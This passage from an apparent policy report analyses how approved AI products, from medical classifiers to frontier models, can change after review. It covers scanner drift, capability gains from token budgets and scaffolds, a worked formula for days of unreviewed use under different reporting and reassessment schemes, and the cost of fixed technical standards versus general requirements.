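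*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated scanner update that made mammograms sharper and abruptly changed a model's balance between missed cancers and false alarms. The paper also tests a correction that adjusts the model's scores until their distribution matches the original one. The correction needs no confirmed diagnoses and worked with as few as 250 new cases. However, if cancer were more common among the new patients, the correction could hide the increase. It would also change how an approved product behaves, so an authority might want to assess the method beforehand.

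### Tools and run-time computing

A frontier model can instead become more capable than it was when assessed. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, and let them use far more tokens than most evaluations allow. The models could summarise their earlier work when their context windows filled up, and could submit another answer if the first was wrong. With these simple techniques, the larger token budgets substantially improved results on cybersecurity, mathematics and software tasks.

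AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gain in cybersecurity as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

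Models in the cyber tests received confirmation when they succeeded, which may have helped them. In separate tests on simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular expertise from the operator. As tokens get cheaper, more people can afford these budgets, so a fall in price alone can change what an approved model does in practice.

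Tools and instructions also matter. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) kept the model and its reasoning setting fixed and varied the scaffold (the software and instructions around the model). One scaffold required OpenAI's coding agent Codex to report difficulties before continuing. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the scaffolds that scored higher also cost more to run. The gain may come partly from extra computing, although a better agent can also cost more because it gets further in the game.

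Davidson, Denain and colleagues noticed the problem before today's agents existed. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reviewed techniques such as tool use, prompting and scaffolding. It estimated that getting the same improvement from extra training would have taken more than five times as much training computing for most techniques, and more than 20 times as much for some. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates come from existing results on older models, so the ratios may not hold today.

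Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, conclude that testing a model before release is not enough, because developers cannot foresee everything that others will build with it. They suggest asking what a person with given resources could get the model to do in a given time, and monitoring its use after release. They also want duties for companies that build systems on models, though they accept that the model itself still matters a great deal. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if some responsibility moved to other companies, but the test results support their main point.

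### A measure of unreviewed use

The review lag differs from one change to the next, so a comparison of schemes needs an average. Suppose a developer reports a fraction r of its material changes, and the authority takes t days to review each reported change and reassesses the whole product every T days. An unreported change can happen at any time between two reassessments, so on average people use it for T/2 days before the authority examines it.

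If updates go live while the authority reviews them, the average unreviewed use per material change, in days, is:

r·t + (1 − r)·T/2

If reported changes must wait for the review, only the unreported ones contribute:

(1 − r)·T/2

The price of waiting is an average delay of r·t days per change.

With illustrative figures of r = 0.8, t = 60 and T = 365, reported changes contribute 0.8 × 60 = 48 days of unreviewed use and unreported ones contribute 0.2 × 182.5 = 36.5 days. The total is 84.5 days if reported updates go live at once and 36.5 days if they wait for review. Waiting therefore replaces 48 days of unreviewed use with 48 days of delay, which also holds back urgent safety fixes unless the rule exempts them.

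The next table adds a list that the authority reassesses every 90 days and an individual authorisation whose holder reports only half of its changes. The inputs are also invented.

| Scheme | r | t | T | Unreviewed days if updates go live | Unreviewed days if they wait | Average delay if they wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation, most changes reported | 0.8 | 60 | 365 | 84.5 | 36.5 | 48 |
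| List, frequent reassessment | 0.8 | 60 | 90 | 57 | 9 | 48 |
| Authorisation, half of changes reported | 0.5 | 60 | 365 | 121 | 91 | 30 |

The list does better than the poorly reported authorisation under either rule. It still does better, at 57 days against 91, if its updates go live immediately while updates under the authorisation have to wait. But the advantage comes entirely from more frequent reassessment and better reporting, so an authorisation that was reassessed as often and reported on as well would get the same results.

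The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Changes are spread evenly over time, and developers are no more likely to hide dangerous ones than harmless ones.
- A full reassessment takes no time and finds every unreported change.
- Nobody discovers an unreported change earlier, for example after a crash.
- A scheduled reassessment does not cut short a review that is already under way.

The last assumption overstates the list's delay. With a full reassessment every 90 days, the authority would often reach a reported change before the separate 60-day review of that change had finished. Allowing for this cuts the average wait for a reported change from 60 days to 40, and the list's total from 57 days to 41.

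The result is also an average per change, not a share of the year. A product with 12 material changes a year and an average of 36.5 unreviewed days per change would have 438 unreviewed days in total. The total can exceed 365 because several unreviewed changes can be in use at once.

Many schemes, including the FDA's 510(k) route, have no fixed date for a full reassessment. Unreported changes would then build up and, even if they were a small share of all changes, eventually make the approval out of date, however quickly the reported changes were reviewed.

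When performance changes but the software does not, the developer has no update to report. The average wait for the next reassessment is then T/2, or about 183 days if reassessment is yearly and 45 days if it happens every 90 days. Even then, the authority will find the problem only if it tests the product on current patients and equipment. Continuous monitoring can be much faster. Kelly and colleagues, for example, noticed the high recall rates in about two weeks.

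### The effect of a pre-agreed change plan

A pre-agreed change plan removes some changes from the queue. Let p be the share of all material changes that the plan covers, and assume that the developer would otherwise have reported them. If the agreed tests count as the authority's review, unreviewed use when updates go live becomes:

(r − p)·t + (1 − r)·T/2

Suppose the plan covers half of the reported changes in the first example, so that p = 0.4. Unreviewed use falls from 84.5 days to 60.5. If reported changes must wait, the average delay falls from 48 days to 24, but unreviewed use stays at 36.5 days because the plan does not affect unreported changes.

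These gains depend on the agreed tests being good enough to replace a review of each version. If they are not, the planned changes are effectively unreviewed until the next full reassessment. That would add 0.4 × 182.5 = 73 days and raise the total under the waiting rule from 36.5 days to 109.5, so a weak plan could be worse than no plan.

*AEGIS*, published in October 2026, describes how software could apply such a plan to a program that predicts sepsis. The software tests each retrained version on the same 4,067 patients. It rejects any version that detects less than 65% of cases, and sends the rest to clinicians if they detect less than 66% or correctly clear less than 60% of patients without sepsis. The gap between 65% and 66% is narrow, so clinicians have few borderline versions to consider. The software also raises an alarm if new data differ too much from the old. The experiment used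 public data to show that the procedure works, but did not establish that the sepsis program was fit for patients.

### The cost of deciding in advance

Frequent reassessment and detailed tests take staff time. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses a similar choice in law. A rule settles in advance what people must do, such as driving at no more than 50 km/h. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its detailed meaning only when someone applies it to a case. Kaplow argues that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires.

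A technical standard with fixed pass marks, like the one Chinese AI providers use, is a rule in Kaplow's sense, despite its name. A requirement to show that a product is "safe enough" is closer to what Kaplow calls a standard. The comparison isn't exact, because an authority normally decides on an application before people use the product, whereas a court usually judges a driver afterwards. But the developer has often built the product before the authority decides, so it still risks having guessed wrong about what the authority would accept.

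Suppose it costs 2,000 more staff-days to write a published technical standard than to issue a general requirement. Each later application then saves 80 staff-days, counting both the authority's work and the applicant's. The authority recovers the cost after:

2,000 / 80 = 25 products

A car regulator could pass that number quickly, but an authority for frontier models might take years because few companies make them. Only products that one standard can cover count towards the number. The FDA authorises more than 300 AI-enabled devices a year, but a test for programs that read chest X-rays is no use for one that predicts sepsis.

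Frequent revision raises the number of products needed to break even. If the authority revises the standard three times, at 1,000 staff-days each, the total work rises to 5,000 staff-days, and it takes 63 products to save that much. Developers may also have to learn each new version and repeat their tests, which reduces the saving per product.

In cybersecurity, a standard for frontier models could need revision very often. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models did much better than that trend. At that rate, the time horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year. Tests that were hard enough in January could therefore be too easy by December, although the pace also depends on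 how much computing the tests allow.

Reassessing listed products more often also takes staff time. If each full reassessment takes 20 staff-days, moving from one a year to four adds 60 staff-days per product. That leaves 20 of the 80 staff-days that the published standard saves, so the authority would need 100 products to recover its original 2,000 staff-days in the first year. If a product stayed on the list for a second year, the extra reassessments would take 120 staff-days in total, more than the 80 the standard had saved.
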